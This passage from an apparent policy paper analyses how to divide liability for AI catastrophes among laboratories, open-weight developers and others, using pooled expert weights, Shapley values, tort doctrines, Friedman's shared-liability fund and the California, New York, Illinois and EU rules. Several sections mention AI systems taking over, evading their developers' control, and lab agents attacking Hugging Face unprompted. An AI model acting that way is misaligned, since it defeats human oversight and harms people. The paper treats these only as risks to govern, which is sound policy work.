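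Dietrich and List conclude that linear pooling is well justified as a fair procedure for representing everyone's opinion, but not as a way to use evidence. For that purpose they recommend logarithmic pooling if the experts share information, and multiplying the probabilities without taking a root if each has separate information. Two experts who each gave takeover 70% for independent reasons would then justify a weight of about 91%, assuming that neither started out favouring any pathway. But if both had got their 70% from the same paper, multiplying would count that paper twice. AI researchers read much of the same public work, while some also know things that their employers haven't published, so neither assumption about their information is exactly right.

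Pettigrew (2017) points out in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* that if a surveyed expert's answers are inconsistent, perhaps because they sum to 110%, a linear pool will typically be inconsistent too, while a logarithmic pool never is. Pettigrew's earlier work, however, supports linear pooling as a way to make opinions more accurate.

Linear pooling is probably the better choice for a public body that has to divide a bill, because the parties can see how each expert affected the result and no expert has a veto. The figures in the example still range from 37.8% to 52.7% for the same two opinions, so the body should choose its method before it knows what the experts will say.

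### Ranges and rankings

Another option is to report the disagreement by giving each share as a range. The leader's share is then 21.5% to 60.5%, the follower's is 12% to 14.5%, the open-weight developer's is 10% to 12.5%, and everyone else's is 15% to 54%.

The last range is narrow only because X and Y happen to give misuse similar weights. A third observer, Z, who gave misuse a weight of 80% and the other pathways 10% each, would put the open-weight developer's share at 25%. The follower's range is more trustworthy, because no set of weights can take its share below 10% or above 15%. An analyst who publishes a range should therefore also publish the lowest and highest shares that any weights could produce, which for the leader are 15% and 80%.

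A range is an honest answer to give a journalist, but it doesn't help an insurer much, because an insurer has to charge each company a specific amount. The four parties also can't all be at the bottom or all at the top of their ranges at once, because the lower ends sum to 58.5% and the upper ends to 141.5%, rather than 100%.

Some decisions require only a ranking of the laboratories. A regulator deciding which one to inspect first, or more strictly, doesn't have to know whether the leader bears 21.5% or 60.5% of the responsibility, as long as it bears more than the follower. It does under both X's and Y's weights. The leader's share is at least as large as the follower's in every pathway, so no set of weights can reverse this ranking, though the two would tie if misuse were the only possibility.

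Four of the six comparisons between pairs of contributors come out the same under X and Y. The other two reverse. The leader bears much more than everyone else under X but much less under Y, and the follower and the open-weight developer also change places. If Z also counts as credible, the open-weight developer overtakes the leader. If the regulator accepts any weights, only the comparison between the leader and the follower stays the same.

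A regulator that acted only on robust rankings would therefore have no basis for deciding whether to concentrate on laboratories or on everyone else, which may be the most important question. Adding more credible observers can shorten the list of robust rankings but never lengthen it. The rankings also depend on how the analyst groups people. "Everyone else" is the largest contributor for Y, but if that group is a thousand equally responsible firms, each bears about 0.05%.

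### Limiting the largest error

A cautious regulator could choose the shares that minimise the largest possible error. If the leader's correct share is either 21.5% or 60.5%, the regulator would assign it the midpoint, 41%, which is off by 19.5 points in either case.

Taking the midpoint is the same as averaging the shares when there are two observers, but not when there are more. If a second expert agreed completely with X, the average would rise to 47.5% but the midpoint would stay at 41%. The two most extreme opinions determine the midpoint, regardless of how many experts hold each opinion or how good their reasons are. The midpoints also may not sum to 100%. When the regulator includes Z, they sum to 106.25%, so some of the shares have to come down.

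Treating all errors as equally bad is also questionable, because many people think it is worse to blame someone too much than too little. The jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If each percentage point of excess responsibility counts ten times as much as each point of missing responsibility, the best figure for the leader falls from 41% to about 25%.

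Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, propose a stricter rule, Blackstone consistency, under which nobody should get more blame just because the person assigning it is uncertain. One way to ensure this is to calculate a contributor's blame under every plausible account of what happened and assign the lowest figure. In the case of the two observers, this method gives each party the share it would choose for itself. Those shares total 58.5%, which leaves 41.5% unassigned.

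Triantafyllou and colleagues tested such methods in simulations where several agents controlled one character on a grid or moved together through a network, and the analyst knew their behaviour only approximately. Using a single best estimate typically blamed an agent too much, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. The Blackstone version never blamed an agent too much, but the total blame it assigned fell as the uncertainty grew. The uncertainty in these simulations was about how agents behaved, whereas X and Y disagree about how a catastrophe would happen, so we can learn little about AI risk from the size of these effects. The trade-off between avoiding excessive blame and assigning enough of it should still apply.

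Leaving 41.5% of the responsibility unassigned would be a poor way to fund safety measures, though it might be acceptable in a criminal trial. The unassigned share grows as experts disagree more, so the contributors would benefit from keeping them divided. Triantafyllou and colleagues also warn that assigning too little blame can encourage bad behaviour.

### Waiting to see what happens

X and Y would settle their dispute if they waited for a catastrophe and found out which pathway it took. Halpern notes that once a marksman discovers who had the live bullet, his degree of blame equals his degree of responsibility. Similarly, the leader would bear 80% of the responsibility after a takeover and 15% after a catastrophe by either of the other pathways.

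Waiting until after a disaster to divide responsibility works if courts, companies and records survive. It doesn't work for the worst disasters, which may leave nobody to hold accountable or nobody able to do so. After a takeover, the people who wanted to make the laboratory pay would no longer control the institutions that could force it to. Waiting also can't fund prevention, and it gives a company little reason to avoid harm so large that it could never pay for the damage.

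Waiting to see which catastrophe happens may not settle the argument. A gradual loss of control might have no clear date, and by the time people agreed on one, many of the firms involved might have closed. Even after a sudden disaster, investigators might not know whether a system had acted on its own goals or followed a malicious person's instructions.

A compromise is to set provisional shares now and revise them as evidence arrives. Suppose that at the start of 2026, X had thought there was a 40% chance that a laboratory's agents would attack another company that year without anyone telling them to, and Y had thought there was a 10% chance. The attack on Hugging Face would then be a reason to give X four times as much weight as Y, which would raise the leader's share from 41% to 52.7%. This only works if observers make such predictions in advance and companies report the incidents that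 would test them.

### Pathways that overlap

The weighted-share formula assumes that the pathways are mutually exclusive, but Grey and Segerie note that misuse can enable misalignment and that pressures on a whole system can amplify individual failures. Suppose experts put takeover at 14% and misuse at 4%. Tammet and colleagues' bounds imply that the probability of at least one is between 14%, if every case of misuse also involves a takeover, and 18%, if the two never coincide. With three pathways, the analyst needs to know how often all three occur together as well as how much each pair overlaps.

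The best remedy is to treat each combination as a pathway with its own shares. Suppose that 50 of the 70 points X gives to takeover involve a laboratory that its rivals rushed. Suppose also that the shares in those cases are 60% for the leader, 25% for the follower, 5% for the open-weight developer and 10% for everyone else. X's overall share for the leader then falls from 60.5% to 50.5%, and the follower's rises from 14.5% to 19.5%. If Y gives these cases 8 of its 10 takeover points, the follower's share under Y's weights is 12.8%. The follower's share was nearly the same for X and Y only because the original table left out the follower's effect on the leader's haste.

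One pathway can also pre-empt another, as when Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's breaks it first. A takeover could likewise happen while a slower structural decline was still under way.

Suppose there is a 20% chance of an early takeover and, if it doesn't happen, a 30% chance of a structural catastrophe later. The total risk is 20% + 0.8 × 30%, or 44%. If we assign each catastrophe to the pathway that would actually cause it, takeover accounts for 20 points and structural risk for 24. But preventing every takeover would reduce the total by only 14 points, because a structural catastrophe would still follow in 30% of those cases. Treating the pathways themselves as contributors, the Shapley value gives takeover 17 points and structural risk 27. The leader's share of responsibility is 44.5% when catastrophes are assigned by actual cause and 40.1% when the Shapley value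 is used.

The first method suits a court that will judge whichever catastrophe happens, and the second suits a government deciding how to divide the cost of prevention. The methods give different results only because the two risks overlap, so the results are nearly the same when both risks are small.

Even if one contributor bears a large share of the responsibility, controlling that contributor may not make the world safe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that avoiding existential catastrophe requires avoiding every route to it, and that limiting how independently AI systems act may close off one route but leave misuse possible. X assigns the leader 60.5% of the responsibility, but if takeover became impossible and nothing else changed, X would still expect a 6% chance of catastrophe, which is higher than Y's total probability of catastrophe.

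### Unequal harm

The formula treats all catastrophes as equally bad. An analyst can account for severity by multiplying each pathway's weight by the harm it would do, then rescaling the results to sum to one. Suppose a takeover would do ten times as much harm as a catastrophe from misuse, and a structural catastrophe would do twice as much. Y's weight for takeover then rises from 10% to 40%, while misuse falls from 30% to 12% and structural catastrophe from 60% to 48%. The leader's share under Y's weights rises from 21.5% to 41%. X's takeover weight rises to about 95%, and the leader's share under X's weights rises to 76.5%.

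People can disagree about severity as much as about probability. If Y decided that gradually losing control would be as bad as a takeover, because people could never recover from either, the leader's share would fall back from 41% to 23.9%. Someone who focuses on the early stages of a structural catastrophe, and sees them as merely expensive, would divide responsibility very differently from someone who focuses on how it ends.

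Some people avoid this problem by considering only existential catastrophes. EA Forum's *Total existential risk* explains that different risks can then be compared directly, on the assumption that they differ in probability but not in severity. This assumption works less well for a threshold of a million deaths, which covers both a terrible epidemic and the end of humanity.

Existing surveys offer limited help. In their Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the examples they gave for each level of harm might not be equivalent. They put more than a million deaths and permanent authoritarian rule in the same top category, though permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to more than 100 million deaths. Experts could also imagine different kinds of harm for the same risk. An analyst who multiplied the experts' answers by a single figure for catastrophic harm would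 understate the harm from any pathway that leads to the worst outcomes in the category.

### Choosing the pathway that blames somebody else

Each party in the example has an incentive to emphasise some pathways over others. The leader bears 15% of the responsibility in misuse or structural risk but 80% in takeover, so almost any argument that takeover is unlikely helps it. The follower does best if people worry about structural risk, and the open-weight developer does best if they worry about anything except misuse. Everyone else bears nothing in a takeover. If each party could persuade people to judge it only by its favourite pathway, they would together bear only 30% of the responsibility.

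The parties can also argue about the labels. Chin finds the way researchers categorise catastrophic risks "fairly subjective", and a laboratory that rushed its testing because of competition could call the result structural. In the example, this would cut its share from 80% to 15%, though the facts would be the same. OpenAI told California that every major laboratory has identified the same challenge, which may be true but could have a similar effect.

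Developers can go further and change their products. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) considers AI agents that defer to each user's attitude towards risk. People might then hold the developer less responsible for what the agents do, and the developer might reduce its legal liability. The developer would still be responsible for building a tool that helped people take harmful risks.

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about which risks companies prefer to discuss. It examined 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment. Companies in the roles that experts considered most responsible for a risk were no more likely than others to mention it.

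This is consistent with developers avoiding the pathway that assigns them responsibility, but there are other explanations. Laws already cover discrimination, so companies have a reason to discuss it whatever they think of misalignment. Almost no company mentioned the danger of racing to deploy AI, although a developer that wanted to spread the blame could have cited it. The sample also leaves out several leading developers because they are not publicly listed. Some of them discuss losing control of AI at length, as OpenAI did after the attack on Hugging Face.

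Contributors' incentives are a good reason not to let them supply the pathway weights. In the Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues found that the actors most responsible for addressing AI risks are generally not the most vulnerable to them, so they may have too little reason to act even if they judge the probabilities correctly. Independent experts would be a better source, as long as they agree on definitions and on how to pool their estimates before anyone calculates a share.

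Contributors could still submit evidence, but a regulator could require each of them to use the same pathway weights for every purpose. A leading laboratory that told legislators misuse was the main danger while seeking restrictions on open-weight rivals could not then tell a court that the main danger was structural.

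## Laws and liability schemes that divide responsibility across pathways

Courts usually don't need pathway weights, because they judge past harm and can often find out how it came about. When they can't, they sometimes hold people liable without proof of who caused the loss. Legislators have added schemes for accidents too large for one company to pay for. The table lists four such rules, none of them designed for AI.

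| Rule | What the claimant must prove | Who pays | Closest AI case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-share liability | A particular type of product caused the harm, but nobody can tell whose | Each maker, by its share of sales | Misuse of one of several similar models |
| Proportionate liability | Each defendant wrongfully raised the risk of the harm that occurred | Each defendant, by its contribution to the risk | A takeover that could have begun at any of several laboratories |
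| Joint and several liability | Each defendant's wrong was a cause of the same harm | Any defendant, for the whole amount | An attack or takeover with several known contributors |
| Channelled liability | The accident caused the harm | The operator, then sometimes a common fund | A takeover that begins inside one laboratory |

### Market-share liability

*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) concerned DES, a drug that doctors prescribed to pregnant women and that later caused cancer in some of their daughters. About 200 companies had made it, many to the same formula, and the daughters couldn't find out whose pills their mothers had taken. The Supreme Court of California let them sue if the defendants together had made a substantial share of the DES on the market. Each defendant would pay a fraction of the damages equal to its market share, unless it proved that it couldn't have made the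 pills that the plaintiff's mother took.

Under market-share liability, if an attacker did $10 billion of damage with one of five similar models and investigators couldn't tell which, a developer with 40% of the market would owe $4 billion and one with 5% would owe $500 million. The rule divides the damages among the developers only, so together they bear all of them, whereas the Shapley value for one attacker and five models assigns the developers a sixth in total.

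The right to prove one's innocence would help companies that host their own models more than developers that publish their weights. A host can search its records and may be able to show that the attacker never used its model. A developer that published its weights has no such records, because the copies run on other people's computers. New York's highest court rejected this defence for DES in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989), making companies pay according to the risk they had created nationally, even if they could show that they had not supplied a particular plaintiff's mother. California's version tries to approximate shares of the outcome, while New York's divides the risk.

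Courts have rarely extended market-share liability beyond DES. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court refused to apply it to makers of handguns used in crimes, partly because guns are not identical and their makers marketed them differently. AI models also differ, above all in their safeguards. A developer with excellent safeguards and a large market share would have a strong argument that its part in any misuse is much smaller than its share of sales.

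### Proportionate liability for raising a risk

English law sometimes bases liability on contribution to risk. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), workers had developed mesothelioma, a fatal cancer, after several employers negligently exposed them to asbestos. Scientists couldn't determine which employer's fibres had caused the disease, so no worker could satisfy the "but for" test against any employer. The House of Lords held that it was enough for an employer to have materially increased the risk. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), it added that each employer should pay only in proportion to its contribution to that risk.

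Suppose an AI system takes over and the evidence shows only that it came from one of two careless laboratories, which had run independent risks of 8% and 2%. Under *Barker* they would pay about 80% and 20% of the damages, very close to their Shapley values. If the second laboratory had gone bankrupt, the victims would not recover its 20%. Parliament rejected that result for mesothelioma within months, making each negligent employer liable for the whole amount. The proportionate rule still applies to other diseases, including lung cancer from asbestos.

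This legal rule seems to come closest to the weighted shares in the previous section. A court could use it to divide damages when it doesn't know who was responsible, but probably not when it doesn't know which pathway led to the catastrophe. The House of Lords confined the rule to sources of risk that work in the same way. Earlier, in *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988), it had refused to relax the ordinary test for a premature baby who lost most of his sight. A doctor's mistake had exposed him to too much oxygen, but several unrelated conditions could also have caused the damage. Two laboratories whose systems might each have escaped resemble the asbestos employers. A laboratory whose system might have escaped and a criminal who might have misused another company's model look more like the competing causes in *Wilsher*.

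### Joint and several liability

If several people's wrongs combine to cause one indivisible harm, many legal systems let the victim recover the whole loss from any of them, whatever that person's share of the responsibility. Whoever pays can then try to recover a fair share from each of the others.

In a misuse case, whether liability is joint and several can matter more than which formula sets the shares. Suppose a court finds an attacker 90% at fault for a $10 billion loss and a negligent developer 10%, and the attacker has no money. If each is liable only for its own share, the developer pays $1 billion and the victims bear the other $9 billion. If liability is joint and several, the developer pays the full $10 billion. Many American states have limited joint and several liability for this reason. California keeps it for economic losses but makes each defendant pay only its own share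 of losses such as pain and suffering.

The claimant must still show that the developer was negligent and that the attacker's crime doesn't relieve the developer of liability. American courts often treat a later crime as breaking the chain of causation if nobody could have foreseen it. But under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the case law, a third person's act doesn't excuse a defendant if the likelihood of that act made the defendant's conduct negligent. This rule would apply to a developer that negligently failed to guard against bioterrorists.

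A developer would not necessarily escape liability by showing that every other developer was equally careless. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case in which a tugboat's owner breached the duty of care by not equipping it with a working radio receiver, although tugboats commonly went without one. A receiver cost little compared with the cargo that the tug lost. By the same reasoning, a safeguard that costs little compared with the harm it prevents could be legally required even if no laboratory uses it.

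### Channelling liability to one operator

Nuclear law avoids most arguments about shares of responsibility by choosing the defendant in advance. Under the main international conventions, the operator of a nuclear plant is liable for an accident whether or not it was at fault, and victims can't sue the companies that designed or supplied the reactor. American law gets a similar result by having the operator's insurance cover anyone who is liable. Victims then only have to prove that the accident caused their losses.

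The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 also pools money across the American nuclear industry. In 2024 each site carried about $500 million of insurance. If an accident cost more, every operator would have to contribute up to about $160 million for each large reactor it ran, wherever the accident happened, for a total of about $16 billion. The Act caps liability at roughly that amount. Kierans and colleagues note that a cap makes compensation quicker but does not limit the harm.

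A law that makes one party liable for all the harm would suit a takeover that starts inside one company. The laboratory that ran the system would be liable, and nobody would have to trace the flaw to a cloud provider, a data supplier or a rival that made the laboratory hurry. This would be simple for victims, but it would assign all the responsibility to the laboratory even if others had contributed. The rival would owe nothing unless the laboratory could recover money from it.

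Misuse fits the nuclear model less well. Kierans and colleagues point out that nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by third parties if the operators' security was inadequate, and conclude that AI companies should stay responsible for downstream harm, even when others misuse their systems. That seems right for a company whose poor security lets thieves copy its weights. But nuclear fuel is supposed to stay at a licensed site, while a developer may publish its weights. A channelling law would then have to define whether the "operator" is the attacker, the owner of a rented computer or the original developer.

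### Friedman's shared residual liability

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that if a frontier AI firm caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay all the damages, every other frontier firm would have to help cover the rest through a common fund. The proposal is modeled on state guaranty associations, through which American insurers pay claims against an insurer that has failed.

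Friedman supports shared liability mainly because AI firms are "judgment proof", meaning they could do far more damage than they could pay for, which weakens their incentive to prevent it. The coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and a virus designed with AI could be worse. Shared liability would also give a firm's rivals a reason to prevent it from causing harm. They might monitor one another, share alignment tools that are hard to profit from, or form a mutual insurer that charges careless members more. Friedman thinks they could do all this faster than a regulator could write rules.

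Each firm would pay in proportion to its riskiness, which a formula would estimate from inputs like the computing power it uses, the number of parameters in its models and its revenue from AI. Friedman compares this to how the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, sets banks' contributions.

### The judgement inside the formula

A single liability formula for every kind of catastrophe can't be neutral about the pathways, even if it looks neutral. Suppose a firm worth $50 billion causes $150 billion of damage, which leaves $100 billion for firms A, B and C to pay. A uses the most computing power, B sells to the most businesses, and C is a small developer that publishes its weights. For simplicity, assume that parameter count follows computing power.

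Suppose also that A, B and C share responsibility for takeover risk according to computing power, since the largest training runs produce the most capable systems, and for structural risk according to revenue, since revenue reflects how widely firms have adopted the technology. For misuse, A and B each bear 20% and C bears 60%, because nobody can monitor or withdraw C's models. The last two columns use the previous section's weights for takeover, misuse and structural risk, which were 70%, 20% and 10% for observer X and 10%, 30% and 60% for observer Y.

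| Firm | Share of computing power | Share of revenue | Bill if the formula averages the two | Bill under X's weights | Bill under Y's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% | $40 billion | $48 billion | $24 billion |
| B | 30% | 70% | $50 billion | $32 billion | $51 billion |
| C | 10% | 10% | $10 billion | $20 billion | $25 billion |

Averaging computing power and revenue produces the same bills as giving takeover and structural risk a weight of 50% each and misuse none. Counting computing power four times as much as revenue is equivalent to weights of 80% on takeover and 20% on structural risk, again with none on misuse. C pays $10 billion under any mixture of computing power and revenue, although X and Y agree that it should pay at least twice that. Legislators could add a surcharge for publishing model weights, but setting its size would mean deciding how much misuse matters.

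Since liability is due only after a catastrophe, a statute could instead contain three schedules, one for each kind of catastrophe, and apply the one that matches what happened. A would then owe $60 billion after a takeover but $20 billion after a catastrophe of either other kind. Calculating the bill would no longer require weights, but firms would still need them beforehand to decide how much to set aside. After a takeover, A could also save $40 billion by getting the catastrophe classified as another kind, so it would have a strong incentive to dispute the classification.

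Another weakness is that all three of Friedman's suggested inputs measure size. A firm could lower its bill by training a smaller model or earning less, but not by testing the same model more carefully. Friedman wants firms to owe less as they become safer, so the formula would also need a measure of safety, which is much harder to audit than revenue.

### Moral hazard

Friedman's clearest answer to the objection that firms will be more reckless if their rivals pay for their mistakes is an exhaustion threshold. The other firms pay nothing until the responsible firm has run out of money. In the example, the firm that caused the disaster loses its whole $50 billion, as it would under existing law, so the scheme doesn't weaken its incentive to be careful. The victims get another $100 billion from the other firms.

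Friedman isn't sure that exhaustion is always the best trigger. Bankrupting a firm could interrupt important safety work, or let a less scrupulous buyer acquire its staff and technology. The rivals' liability could instead begin at a fixed sum, at some percentage of the firm's resources, or when a public authority decided. But with a fixed trigger of $20 billion, the responsible firm would lose only that amount, and moral hazard would return. Friedman would limit this hazard by treating the rivals' payments as loans that the firm must repay, and by restricting its access to government grants and regulatory safe harbours.

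Friedman also argues that moral hazard already exists, because the public bears whatever a bankrupt firm can't pay. Moving that cost to rivals gives somebody with expertise a reason to object. This is a good argument if rivals can see what they are objecting to. Williams and colleagues doubted that companies can reliably assess one another's models and safeguards, and a laboratory might not want competitors to inspect an unreleased system. Firms would probably have to agree on outside audits, and Friedman suggests that the statute include an antitrust exemption to make clear that they may.

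### Finding the first liable firm

The scheme divides the remainder of a liability that a court has already established. Friedman says it has little effect if courts rarely find firms liable.

This is least likely to be a problem in a takeover. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) suggests making liability easier to establish when a model behaves much like a person committing an intentional tort or crime, by letting the claimant take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. In a misuse case, the attacker might be the only person liable. Since the attacker isn't a frontier firm, the fund would pay only if a court also held a developer responsible.

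A structural catastrophe may have no first defendant. In Critch and Russell's Production Web, companies automate one after another for sensible and apparently lawful reasons. Nobody could identify a firm whose liability exceeded its resources, so the fund would never pay out. The formula might still charge B the most because of its revenue, which mainly reflects a pathway that the scheme doesn't cover.

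Ramakrishnan defends negligence law as the main basis for suing AI developers, but warns that fear of lawsuits discourages them from investigating and disclosing new risks, which society depends heavily on them to do. Ramakrishnan therefore also calls for regulation before harm occurs, with government or neutral experts checking that developers look for these risks.

### What the state laws cover

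Three American states have passed laws of that kind. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on January 1, 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed its final amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its requirements for safety frameworks and independent audits start a year later.

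All three define catastrophic risk in nearly the same words. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's conduct will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a frontier model, one trained with more than 10^26 operations, that does at least one of three things:

- It gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
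- It carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The first item covers misuse and the third covers takeover. The second could cover either, since it applies whether the model or a person chose the target. California's legislative findings refer to "malicious uses and malfunctions", a division that omits structural risk.

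None of the acts defines "materially contribute", so a court could read it as less demanding than the removal test and find that a model contributed to an attack even when a substitute was available. An exclusion in the acts supports that reading. It covers risks from information that is publicly accessible in a similar form, but only from sources other than foundation models (general-purpose models trained on broad data). Under this exclusion, the baseline for marginal risk therefore includes textbooks and websites that contain the same instructions, but not a competitor's chatbot.

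These definitions determine what developers must plan for and report, rather than who pays for a disaster. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. If they don't, California can fine them up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. New York and Illinois also specify that their acts give private citizens no right to sue over violations, though victims keep any claims they have under other law. California's suit against OpenAI likewise relies on other laws.

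### People who intervene between the model and the harm

The acts treat human involvement inconsistently. The first item in the definition assumes that someone uses a model's help to build a weapon, so a terrorist's involvement doesn't exclude the case. The second item, which applies to cyberattacks, covers an attacker who launches an agent and leaves it to disable a power grid, but not one who carefully supervises every step. Closer supervision makes the attacker more culpable, yet it removes the attack from the risks that the developer has to plan for.

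The single-incident rule excludes much of the dispersed misuse described earlier. If 100 criminals each caused $20 million in damage with the same model, the total would be $2 billion, but no single attack would come near the threshold.

*New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, which the New York State Legislature passed in 2025, had an explicit test for such cases. It attributed a harm by an "intervening human actor" to the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented it. The 2026 amendments repealed that test before it took effect.

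The replacement says that nothing in the act stops a large developer from arguing that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for the harm. It doesn't say when that argument should succeed, so if a developer blamed an attacker, a hospital with outdated software or a rival that made it hurry, the court would have to decide under ordinary law. The California and Illinois acts have no equivalent sentence, but developers there could probably make the same arguments in an ordinary lawsuit because those acts leave other law in place.

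### The European code and structural risk

The European Union has a broader list. Its AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers that follow the code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, examples of which include threats to critical sectors and harm to democratic processes, according to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch policy organisation.

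| | The three state laws | The EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Covered, if the model evades control | Covered, as loss of control |
| Misuse | Weapons help, and cyberattacks and some crimes without meaningful human oversight | Weapons, cyber offence and manipulation |
| Causal link | The developer's conduct would materially contribute to a single incident | The risk comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models |
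| Intervening people | No general test; New York preserves the argument that someone else is responsible | No separate test; helping malicious people counts as a risk of the model |
| Structural risk | Not covered | Some effects covered, but not the division among contributors |

The AI Act requires a looser causal link than the state laws do. It covers risks that are specific to a model's high-impact capabilities and can spread widely, without requiring a single incident or a set number of deaths. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives examples that include large-scale discrimination or disinformation and lower barriers to developing weapons. A provider therefore has to consider the harm other people might do with its model. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) also discourages providers from relaxing safeguards to match a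 careless rival, because signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often mean adopting at least the state of the art.

The state definitions exclude structural catastrophes on several grounds. A gradual loss of control is not a single incident, and replacing staff with software does not help anyone build a weapon. Most sudden structural catastrophes are excluded too. Stock market losses from a repeat of the 2010 flash crash would not qualify it as a catastrophe, because the acts do not count lost equity value as property damage. If AI made the United States doubt its nuclear deterrent and strike first, the exclusion for lawful activity of the federal government might apply.

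The European code could cover some of the same harms, such as damage to democratic institutions, but each provider assesses only its own models. Suppose 50 companies' systems together leave a government dependent on AI that its officials can't follow, though each system would have been harmless alone. Each provider could assess its own model honestly and find little to report. The companies and agencies that chose to depend on the systems have no duties under the code, because it applies only to model providers. Europe has also dropped its main proposal for dividing the damages afterwards. Kierans and colleagues note that the EU abandoned its planned AI Liability Directive in early 2025, which leaves most negligence claims to the courts and laws of each member state.
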